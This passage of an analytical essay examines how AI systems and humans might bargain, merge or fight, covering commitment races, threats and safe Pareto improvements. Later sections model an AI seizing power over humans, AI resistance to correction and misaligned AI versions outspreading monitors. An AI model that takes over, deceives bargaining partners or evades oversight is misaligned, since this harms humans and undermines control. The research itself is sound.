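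Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them would also produce a mix, but the successor could then reject options that both original systems prefer, as Harsanyi's theorem predicts. Suppose the successor can either make 50 galaxies each of paperclips and thumbtacks for certain, or take a gamble that yields 110 galaxies of paperclips or 110 galaxies of thumbtacks with equal probability. Both original systems prefer the gamble, because each expects 55 galaxies of what it values instead of 50. The successor refuses the gamble because the product of the scores is zero under either outcome.

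If a successor pursues only agent A's goal, agent B loses much less when the two agents have similar values. With a value overlap of 95%, B still gets 95% of its best achievable value, compared with 97.5% from an equal division. If value is fragile and the overlap is close to zero, B loses nearly everything.

### When the agents expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what happens when they don't. In his main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

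If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20 points. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27 points, because each expects to get the cake. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour it sees. It gives Alice the whole cake if Alice's weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one-third, and halves the cake if Alice's weight is in between.

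Critch proved that any efficient joint policy has to do two things. It must use each agent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that agent, and it must shift weight over time towards the agent who predicted the successor's observations better:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the agent gave to what happened

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.5. If the event happens, the products of weight and probability are 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing each by their total gives A a new weight of about 0.64 and B about 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the products are 0.05 and 0.25, so A's weight drops to about 0.17. When both agents have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's.

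Both agents can expect to gain from letting their weights shift on the curve v = 1 − u², where u is A's payoff and v is B's. With fixed equal weights, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.75. If the weights instead start at about 0.41 for A and 0.59 for B and shift once, after the same event, A expects about 0.57 and B expects about 0.80, each by its own forecast.

The effect can also build up. Ten such events in a row raise A's weight from 0.5 to more than 0.99. On a straight frontier, a single shift from equal weights gives A everything. B agreed to this in advance because it thought the bet was fair, but it will later regret agreeing. Critch and Russell (2017) therefore note in *Servant of Many Masters* that the contract may help negotiations only if both parties will still uphold it after its bets are settled.

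Perhaps a successor shouldn't settle such bets at all. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer the duel, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues call this "spurious unanimity" and argue that society needn't respect it. They apply the Pareto condition only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Under this condition, the successor averages the agents' beliefs as well as their utilities.

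Dai gave an example in which agents would reject an average of this kind. Two AI systems find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 points, and the contents are worth 3. Each system expects 2.7 points from trying its own guess, which is more than the dollar is worth. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, expects 1.35 points from trying it, which is less than the dollar is worth, and leaves the safe alone. The original systems foresee this and refuse to merge.

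Critch's result is the better guide to what agents would agree to, because a voluntary merger depends on what they believe. An outside observer might still side with the successor, since at most one of the guesses can be right. Critch's result matters less if advanced agents come to agree about the facts. Critch also assumes that each agent already knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. An agent that thinks the other has seen useful evidence might prefer to give up some of its weight in exchange for that evidence.

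### Could real agents merge?

One objection is that an AI system may not have a utility function to merge. Its values might be spread through a neural network and mixed with everything else it has learned. Supporters of merging reply that systems with cleanly separable values would have an advantage because they could cooperate more easily. They also point out that two systems could negotiate over the design of a successor without writing down their values, although they would then have no simple formula for combining those values.

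*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's result to agents who can't rank every pair of options. It represents each agent by a set of utility functions rather than one, and combines these with a set of weighted sums. This helps with an agent that is undecided between several goals, but not with one whose choices don't follow expected utility at all.

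A more practical difficulty is that agents can gain by lying. Critch mentions that Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without a deal. On the curve v = 1 − u², if A would score 0 without a deal but convinces B that it would score 0.4, the Nash solution gives A about 0.73 instead of 0.58, and B about 0.47 instead of 0.67.

An agent can also gain by hiding that it is easy to satisfy. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 galaxies, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every galaxy equally, while B's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution gives B about 33 galaxies. B would get 50 if it pretended to value every galaxy equally, so the agents that gain most from an honest deal may have a strong reason to misrepresent their values.

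Peitler designed a procedure that discourages inflated claims. Each agent proposes a deal and states how good it would be for each agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the proposals differ, the agents vote in turn on the one with the highest total. Any agent that thinks the claim about it is too high can reject the deal and receive the claimed value instead. The others then get only what they would have had without a deal, so the proposer loses by exaggerating. But agents must know one another's utilities to make accurate claims, so the procedure doesn't help when those utilities are secret. This might be less of a problem for agents that could inspect each other's code.

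Even honest agents would have to check what the successor will do. Checking during construction, as Dai suggested, is probably easier than inspecting a rival, but the agents would still have to put a chosen goal into a powerful new mind. Critch describes that as difficult even when the goal belongs to a single person.

Merging values is harder if value is fragile. If A and B would fight because a tiny difference in values makes each one's ideal future worthless to the other, then an equally tiny error in the goal of a shared successor could make its future worthless to both. The error would have to be smaller than the difference between A's and B's values. If value is less fragile, they can tolerate a larger error, but they also have less need for a successor. Agents who don't trust themselves to build one accurately enough can still divide the resources and keep their own goals.

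Human control could also prevent a merger. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that such a system seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or with one that answers to different people. The two systems would have to agree on who could shut down the merged system. A designer who wants to keep that power might therefore have to accept a system that is worse at making peace.

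## Why might capable agents fight when a deal would suit both?

Agents that can divide resources, trade or merge usually have a better option than fighting. Clifton, building on Fearon, lists reasons why agents that maximise expected utility might still fail to reach a deal. They may have private information that they can't or won't share. They may be unable to make binding promises, which matters most when the prize is indivisible. They may also fail to settle on the same deal when several would be acceptable. Some agents have preferences that make conflict less bad for them, which worsens all the other problems. Clifton thinks this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

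### Secrets and bluffs

Consider again two people, A and B, who can divide $100 or fight for it with even odds. Fighting would cost A $20. It would cost B either $30 or $5, and only B knows which, though A thinks the higher cost has a 70% chance. A makes one final demand. If B's cost is high, B will settle for $20, and if it is low, B will settle for $45. So A can safely demand $55, or demand $80 and risk a fight. The risky demand is worth more on average:

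0.7 × $80 + 0.3 × $30 = $65

A therefore takes the risk, and they fight three times in ten. Each fight wastes $25, even though they agree about each other's strength and neither has made a mistake.

B could tell A that fighting would do it little harm. But B would want to say this even if fighting would do it great harm, so A has no reason to believe it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and largely ignored such warnings. A state can make a warning more believable by doing something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. As Fearon points out, such signals often work because they create a real risk of war, so they may make war more likely.

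Secrets can also make both sides too optimistic about winning, which shrinks or removes the bargaining range. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed it if it had said so. States also rarely reveal their war plans, because secrecy helps them win.

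More capable agents might be able to prove what they can now only assert. If B could show A reliable accounts of its costs, it would do so whenever they were low, so A could take silence as a sign that they were high. A can therefore learn about B's costs whether or not B shows them. This fails if the proof would also reveal something dangerous, such as the design of a secret weapon. Clifton suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem by making copies of themselves that would inspect each other and report back only what the originals needed to reach a deal.

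Similar values reduce the temptation to gamble. Suppose that A and B each value a dollar in the other's hands at 80 cents. B will now let A have $75 rather than fight, even if its costs of fighting are low, and will give up everything if they are high. Demanding $75 is therefore safe for A, and worth $95 to it ($75 plus 80% of the remaining $25). Demanding everything is worth only $91 on average, so A demands $75. If they valued each other's dollars at only 50 cents, A would still gamble.

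### Promises that nobody can rely on

Two agents may know everything about each other and still fight because one of them can't promise to keep a deal. This is a *commitment problem*. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a valley that will yield $100 a year for ten years. A war costs each side $100, and the winner gets all the remaining harvests. Today the odds are even, so fighting is worth $400 to each. After the first harvest, B will have a better army and an 80% chance of winning. It could then expect $620 from a war over the remaining $900, so it would leave A with at most $280. Even if B also gave A the whole first harvest, A would get only $380, so A attacks now.

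Both would do better by sharing every harvest equally, which is worth $500 to each. But once B became stronger, it would have a reason to break that agreement. Fearon argues that preventive war happens because the rising side can't credibly promise future payments. If it could, it could pay the declining side not to attack, so a change in power is not enough to cause the war.

A similar problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose the first to attack wins the prize 70% of the time, and each side's losses from war equal a tenth of the prize's value. A surprise attack is then worth 60% of the prize on average. No division can give both sides that much, so at least one of them always has a reason to attack.

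Indivisible prizes lead to the same difficulty, because the loser of a lottery may not accept the result. In Clifton's example, two countries could toss a coin for a holy site that they can't share. Suppose the site is worth 1 to the country that gets it and 0 to the other, and a war would give each country an even chance of winning the site but do each of them damage worth 0.1. For the country that loses the toss, accepting the result is worth 0 and fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

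How far the agents' values differ matters a great deal in all three cases. With a value overlap of 0.9, taking one harvest and then surrendering the valley is worth $910 to the declining state, so it prefers that to fighting now for an expected $850. With an overlap above 0.5, an equal division is better for both sides than a surprise attack. With an overlap of at least 0.8, the loser of the coin toss will accept the result without being forced to.

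AI systems may also become much better than states at making credible promises. They could let others inspect their code, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why they might still fight. AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they learn to build such successors. Even if they could build one, doing so might take so long that a rival would gain a decisive lead. And some agents may be too complex to inspect. For example, the only way to learn how willing a distant civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power, and others might be unable to tell whether it had disclosed the right information.

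Perfect honesty and perfect commitment might remove these two causes of war, but Clifton warns that small steps towards them might not reduce the damage. Such steps could even make things worse, because an agent that becomes better at keeping promises also becomes better at committing to threats, so it may threaten others more often.

### The same values but different beliefs

Agents that want exactly the same thing can still clash if they disagree about how to get it. Suppose an asteroid threatens 100 people, and two agents both care only about how many of them survive. They have enough material for only one device. A is 90% sure that only a laser will work, and B is 90% sure that only a bomb will. Each expects 90 survivors if its own device is built and 10 if the other's is. A therefore expects B's device to save only 11% as many people as A's would. Although the agents have identical,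 agent-neutral values, their disagreement has the same effect as a value overlap of 0.11.

If a fight over the material has even odds and would cost ten lives, each agent expects 40 survivors from fighting:

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = 40

Tossing a coin would give each agent an expected 50 survivors, so both prefer that to fighting. But the loser of the toss then expects only 10 survivors if it keeps its word and 40 if it fights. These agents therefore need a binding agreement just as much as two agents with opposing values would.

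They could instead try to settle the facts. Fearon cites an argument by Harsanyi that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. On this view, disagreements come from private information, which the two agents have a strong reason to share. But the argument assumes that they reason perfectly and start from the same assumptions. Real agents might disagree about the same evidence because the problem is too complex for either to analyse fully. Even with shared values, A may be tempted to exaggerate its evidence for the laser to stop B from making what A sees as a fatal mistake.

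The forum question *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?* describes how such a gap might last. A community merges its utility functions, and its members then specialise until they can no longer judge one another's claims. The writer asks whether they would settle disputes any differently from agents with different values, but doesn't answer. The asteroid example suggests they might not. More capable agents could exchange evidence faster, but they might also know more that is hard to explain.

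### Incompatible commitments

Agents that can prove everything they say and keep every promise still have to choose among the deals in the bargaining range. They may fail to agree because each has already committed to a different deal. Clifton calls this *miscoordination*.

On the earlier frontier v = 1 − u², u is A's score and v is B's, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. A thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fair, which gives each side 0.618. B thinks the Nash solution is fair, which gives A 0.577 and B 0.667. Each refuses to take less than its fair share. The demands can't both be met, because if A gets 0.618, B can get at most 0.618. That is less than 0.05 short of B's demand, or about 7% of it. But if neither can back down, each gets 0 instead of more than 0.6.

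Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war. Their values might be very close, because their disagreement is about how to divide the gains from a deal.

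Two copies of the same system would avoid this war if they used the same impartial standard, but they could still fight if each had committed to getting the larger share.

An agent has a reason to make such demands because they work when the other side has not yet committed itself. In an example from DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Neither can check at once what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems.)

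Suppose the resource is worth $100. If neither system commits, each gets $50. If only one commits, it gets $60 and the other gets $40. If both commit, they fight a war that each is equally likely to win and that costs each $20, leaving each with $30 on average. A system that cares only about its own share therefore gains $10 by committing if the other doesn't, and loses $10 if the other does. In an equilibrium, neither system can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The only equilibrium in which both behave the same way is for each to commit at random half the time, so they go to war a quarter of the time.

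Committing is less attractive when the two systems' values are closer, because each system loses more of what it values when it takes a dollar from the other. If each system values a dollar in the other's share at s dollars of its own, each commits with probability (1 − s)/2.

| Value overlap (s) | Chance that each commits | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.25% |

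Similar values therefore help a lot in this example, as long as the systems consider them before committing. Once both have committed, it no longer matters how small their disagreement is.

Greater capability doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system could promise to drop its demand if the other side made an incompatible one. But as DiGiovanni points out, the other side would then have a reason to demand more, so the system might prefer to commit to its demand unconditionally. Clifton suggests a series of fallback rules, each of which applies if the demands under the previous one clash. This might help, but agents would still have to choose their rules without being sure what others would choose.

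### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo's main concern is that agents will commit too early. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself unless it cares enough about its reputation. So whichever agent commits first can control what the other does. For example, if two drivers are heading towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

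Which agent commits "first" depends on what each agent knows, not on when it commits. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will respond to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before it learns much about its rivals. All the agents would do better if they learned and thought more before committing. A very intelligent agent might therefore make its most important decision while it still knows little about bargaining.

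One objection is that costly threats are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among machines too. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a machine might only have to change its code. For example, a friend of his used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have committed to doing it. He adds that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against and may not expect to meet many others who would learn from their behaviour. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks bargaining might matter even more than giving AI systems the right values.

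*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that a superintelligent system could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Bargaining with different ideas of fairness

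Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents to cooperate without first agreeing on what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he imagines you and another agent playing four rounds of a game. If you both cooperate throughout, you each get 12 points, and if neither of you ever cooperates, you each get 8. You think 12 each is fair, but the other agent offers a deal that gives you 9 points and itself 14. Yudkowsky argues that you should refuse, because otherwise everyone who knows how you make decisions will offer you that deal.

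Suppose the other agent honestly believes the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accepted, you would reward agents for adopting standards that favour themselves. But you could safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and the other agent 11. It would get less than the 12 it could have had under your standard, and you would get less than the 11 you could have had under its standard, so neither of you gains by disagreeing. Both of you still do better than 8.

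Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Each agent prepares a list of deals that get steadily worse for both sides, and they look for one both can accept.

A reader named Stuart suggested a version in which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. On the frontier v = 1 − u², A would get 0.577 and B would get 0.618. This wastes some value but avoids a fight. Each side gets about 93% of what it demanded, whereas both would get nothing if they stood firm.

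B can't gain by exaggerating under Stuart's version. If B claimed that its fair share was 0.8, it would still get 0.618, but A's payoff would fall from 0.577 to 0.447. B could therefore hurt A without losing anything itself. Another reader objected that this leaves agents open to anyone who would harm them when there is no penalty for doing so. Under Yudkowsky's original rule, B would also lose a little each time it asked for more, which gives it a reason to be honest.

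Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that each agent already has a view of what is fair, and doesn't explain how to arrive at one. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. In either form, the rule deters only rivals who know about it before they commit. An agent that has already bound itself to a higher demand, expecting others to give in, may still end up fighting.

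### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't prevent every clash might still make clashes less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised the idea. Agents don't have to agree on what is fair, because they can keep their original demands and change only what happens when those demands clash.

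They could, for example, agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a powerful successor. A insists on a 50% share, while B insists on 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but add a clause that takes effect only if both include it. Under that clause, if the talks fail, both will try to seize control without using the device.

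Making conflict less destructive may also make agents more willing to risk it. In the example in which two systems can demand 60%, suppose that a war would leave both with nothing. Each system then commits to its demand 20% of the time, they go to war 4% of the time, and each can expect $48. Now suppose they agree to fight a milder war that would leave each with $30. If they still commit 20% of the time, each can expect $49.20. But if they respond to the lower risk, each commits half the time and can expect only $45, so both are worse off than they were without the agreement.

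DiGiovanni therefore looks for strategies in which an agent's demands are the same as if the other side had refused the safe Pareto improvement. This may be hard to verify, because it means checking what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Agents might also disagree about which improvement to use, which would leave them with another bargaining problem. He and his colleagues showed in 2024 that agents with certain beliefs about one another would all choose the same improvement. That improvement would leave each agent no worse off than if it had given in completely, but he thinks some of the assumptions behind the result need more work.

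Computing a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied agreements that the parties can verify afterwards. For some cases, they found efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, and they proved that other cases are computationally hard.

### Threats and surrogate goals

Fearon's agents use war to get a larger share of the prize. An agent can also threaten to create something it doesn't want, just because its rival would hate it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

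Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could wipe out the gains from moral trade. If Bob always gives in to threats to make animals suffer, no animals suffer, but he may lose most of his resources. People with good values may be especially vulnerable because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. If some threats are carried out, the harm may be far out of proportion to the resources used. Suppose one galaxy full of suffering is as bad as 100 flourishing galaxies are good. If agents use 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats, the suffering outweighs the good even if the other 99% all flourish.

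More capable agents could make more credible threats, so capability alone doesn't remove this danger. A legal system that reliably prevented threats might, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would necessarily accept one.

Threats become less useful as agents' values get closer, provided the values are agent-neutral. If Alice cared about animals as much as Bob does, carrying out her threat would hurt her too, so he would have little reason to believe it. They could still disagree about the ideal future. Two utilitarians with different ideas of bliss would both hate a galaxy full of suffering, so neither could easily use one to threaten the other. Two egoists can still threaten each other, because each can cause the other pain without feeling it.

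A *surrogate goal* is meant to direct threats at something harmless. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. In Clifton's example, Bob could build a successor that dislikes simulated clouds as well as the mistreatment of animals. If the successor gives in to threats about clouds as often as to threats about animals, and simulating clouds takes slightly fewer resources than mistreating animals, Alice will prefer to threaten it with clouds. She gets as much from Bob as before, but if she carries out a threat, no animals suffer.

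The surrogate goal therefore protects Bob from harm if Alice carries out her threat, but not from having to pay. It works only if Alice believes that the successor really minds clouds. DiGiovanni adds that Bob may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, he might set his demands knowing that he had little to lose if Alice carried out a threat, and she would have less reason to cooperate.

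### Preferences that favour conflict

The causes of conflict described so far can affect agents that see war only as a loss, but some agents might partly enjoy it. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and a war is worth $30 to each after its cost. If they care only about money, each will accept any share above $30. Now suppose each also loses 50 cents' worth of satisfaction for every dollar the other gets. Each will then insist on at least $43.33, which shrinks the range of acceptable deals from $40 to about $13. This kind of spite has the same effect as a negative value overlap.

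Clifton also describes an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred deal. If two such agents want different deals, they will act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely. Milder spite or a taste for risk is more plausible, and either makes private information, weak promises and miscoordination more dangerous.

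Intelligence doesn't remove spite, because a spiteful agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards. Spite might come from training. If developers repeatedly select whichever system scores highest relative to its opponents, a system can succeed by lowering their scores as well as by raising its own. Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for how spite evolves in animals. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward spite.

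Agents don't have to differ much to fight out of spite. Two copies of a spiteful agent have the same psychology, but each wants the other to do badly. A small amount of spite matters less between two otherwise friendly agents than between two egoists, because the friendly agents' concern for each other can offset it.

### Can aligned systems fight against their overseers' wishes?

An AI system might try to do what its overseers want and still end up in a conflict they would have rejected if they had understood the choices leading to it. Suppose two companies each have such a system, and both would much rather share a market than ruin each other. Each company approves a rule that its system should never accept less than a fair share, but nobody notices that the two systems measure fairness differently. Because both systems follow the rule, they cannot agree on how to split the market, and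 both companies go bankrupt.

A system could also misunderstand what its overseers want. People sometimes bargain out of anger or hold grudges they later regret, and a system that learned from their behaviour might treat those reactions as their real values. Clifton thinks learning human preferences is especially hard when several parties are involved, because what a person does then depends on what they expect the others to do.

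Asking the overseers would often prevent such mistakes, but they may not understand commitments any better than the system does, and a conflict may leave nobody to ask. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, the system could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible.

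The main counterargument is that a sufficiently capable and well-aligned system would foresee these problems and avoid them. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that humans or earlier systems might rule them out first, for example by making a crude commitment that their successors can't undo. This is most likely if AI systems learn to make binding commitments before they learn to reason well about them. Clifton therefore proposes giving overseers guidance on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage. The guidance would only need to keep early systems from locking in a disastrous choice, which doesn't require solving bargaining theory.

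Some early evidence suggests that AI systems have difficulty reasoning about such commitments. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported an informal impression that the models he and his colleagues had tried were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes his plan to test models more systematically for behaviour and reasoning that would rule out such improvements.

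## What happens when one agent is much stronger than the other?

An agent that is sure to win has little reason to compromise, so even a small difference in values can matter. Carlsmith's example, mentioned earlier, is an AI that is 99% satisfied with a human-run world but might still seize power for the last 1%. He assumes that it is superintelligent and could take over very easily, in many different ways. It therefore needn't worry about failing, and can probably find a method it doesn't mind using. Its choice then depends on the other two of his five factors, which are how much it would value ruling and how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option. Ruling only has to be slightly better than that option, and more power helps at least slightly with most long-term goals.

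The overlap model leads to the same conclusion. If the AI is certain to win and its value overlap with humans is 0.99, letting humans have everything is worth 0.99 to it, and fighting is worth 1 − c, where c is the value the AI loses by fighting. Fighting is better for the AI whenever c is less than 0.01.

War is still avoidable, because humans who are certain to lose would accept any terms. The AI prefers a deal to war as long as

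humans' share of the resources ≤ c/(1 − s)

If c is 0.001, an AI with no value overlap would let humans keep at most 0.1% of the resources. An AI with an overlap of 0.99 would let them keep up to 10%, a hundred times as much. The value to humans of the other 90% depends on how much they like the AI's ideal future, and they may like it much less than the AI likes theirs.

An AI with an inhibition against taking power weighs it against what it would gain. If it would gain only the last 1% of the value of its best future, an inhibition that outweighs slightly more than 1% of that value is enough to stop it. But an AI that refuses to kill or lie might find a route to power that requires neither. An inhibition is reliable only if it covers every route, and Carlsmith thinks very virtuous agents might have such an inhibition because they value fairness, legitimacy and pluralism for their own sake.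 Without such an inhibition, his argument applies even if humans would love the AI's ideal future.

### Better than war but worse than before

What would a much stronger AI offer humans instead of a war? Mohseni answers this with a model in which humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it, which gave them a payoff of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI then makes resources more productive in human hands. In his main illustration they become three times as productive:

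human payoff = 1 − e^(−3 × human share)

Humans now need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

The AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share of the resources, provided humans get enough to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction of that output, and Mohseni calls this fraction the AI's independence. At an independence of 0 it produces nothing without humans, and at 1 it doesn't need them. The AI's payoff is a mixture of its own output and the human payoff, and α measures how much it cares about humans.

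Consider first an AI that doesn't care about them. Suppose it could produce 100 points with human help and all the resources, but only 50 points alone. It would give up to half of the resources for that help. Humans need a third, so any share between a third and a half leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. If the AI could produce 80 points alone, it would give up at most a fifth, and no deal could restore what humans had before. In general, exchange can keep humans as well off as before only if

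independence < 1 − share humans need

where the share they need must also be enough to keep them working. Capability makes no difference here. An AI that is ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but it can also produce ten times as much alone.

Even an AI that depends on humans may give them a poor deal, because their disagreement point can be much worse than life before AI. If talks failed, the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials without any violence. Suppose this would leave them with half the payoff they had before AI. An AI with all the bargaining power then has to offer them only about 13% of the resources to match that payoff. Both sides accept this deal willingly and it is on the Pareto frontier, so a test for war or waste alone would not detect the humans' loss.

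Humans can also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. Against a fully independent AI that doesn't care about them, they would need to be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce. Being able to destroy 40 points of output would be enough if the AI could produce 100, but not if it could produce 1,000. An AI deterred by this threat would still prefer a world without humans.

Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise the human share, but never above the value of what humans contribute. Competition among humans lowers that share, and if several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of people who control the supply of computing need no care (α) from the AI until its independence passes 0.92, while everyone else already needs an α of 0.81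 when its independence is 0.5. That gap depends on his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail.

### How much must the stronger side care?

An AI that no longer needs humans and has nothing to fear from them will support them only if it cares about them. For each unit of resources it hands over, it loses (1 − α) × capability and gains α × the rise in the human payoff. If it has all the bargaining power, it goes on giving until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. For humans to have at least a third of the resources by then, the AI needs

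α ≥ capability / (capability + 1.10)

where 1.10 is the rate at which the human payoff is rising when humans have a third. Mohseni also proves a slightly lower minimum that applies however the two sides bargain. The table shows both for his illustration, along with the value overlap of an AI whose α is fixed at 0.9.

| AI's capability | Minimum α under any bargaining rule | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Value overlap when α is 0.9 |
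|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.9% |

In this example, humans need a value overlap of about 69% to be as well off as before, whatever the AI's capability. The α needed to reach that overlap approaches 1 as capability grows, but the last column suggests that this does not make every imperfection fatal. An AI with an α of 0.9 and a capability of 100 gets only 9% of its best achievable value from a world in which humans have everything, so its values are far from theirs.

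A fixed α protects people less as technology improves, because the same resources produce more of what the AI wants. Suppose an AI values one human life as much as a million paperclips. It will leave a person alone if the resources that keep them alive could make only a thousand paperclips. If a new invention can turn those resources into a billion paperclips, the AI will take the resources, even though its values haven't changed.

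This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to the value humans get from them. An AI that always wants more resources does not necessarily meet this condition. He solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. When the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, 42% of the combinations required an α between 0.9 and 0.9999, but when it didn't, none required an α above 0.9.

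The premise also fails if humans learn to do more with less at the same rate as the AI. If human productivity always equals the AI's capability in Mohseni's formula, the required α stays at about 0.73. He doubts that humans could keep up for ever, since people need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. His doubt seems plausible for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but much less so for one that mainly wants to finish its current tasks.

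The required α also depends on the choice of units. If the human payoff ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of from 0 to 1, an AI with a capability of 1,000 would need an α of 0.48 rather than 0.999 to behave identically. With insatiable goals, the required α approaches 1 in any fixed units, but no particular value of α shows that an AI is nearly aligned.

If humans value being able to correct the AI, it must care about them to some degree even when its own goals are easy to satisfy. Suppose humans value control as much as consumption, and full control would let them correct the AI half of the time. An AI that already has everything it wants then needs an α of at least 0.5 to accept full human control. If correction always succeeded, it would need 0.67, so better oversight requires an AI that cares more about the people overseeing it.

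### Selection among AI systems

So far we have assumed that the AI is a single agent with fixed values. In practice, developers make many versions of a system, and some spread more than others. If versions that keep more resources for themselves grow faster, then versions that care about humans are at a disadvantage.

Mohseni compares aligned versions that leave humans a share of their resources with misaligned ones that leave them nothing. The misaligned versions spread if

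chance of detection × fraction confiscated < share that aligned versions give away

Suppose aligned versions give away a third of their resources, and monitors confiscate half the resources of any misaligned version they catch. If monitors catch 60% of misaligned versions, those versions lose 30% of their resources on average, which is less than aligned versions give away, so they spread. At a detection rate of 80%, the average loss rises to 40% and misaligned versions die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection gets worse as misaligned versions become more common. If the detection rate starts at 80%, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

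Selection can make a small difference in values matter more over time. In one of Mohseni's simulations, 80% of the AI population starts with an α of at least 0.99, and the systems gradually become more capable and independent. The average human payoff falls below its old level three-quarters of the way through this transition without selection, but only 29% of the way through with fast selection.

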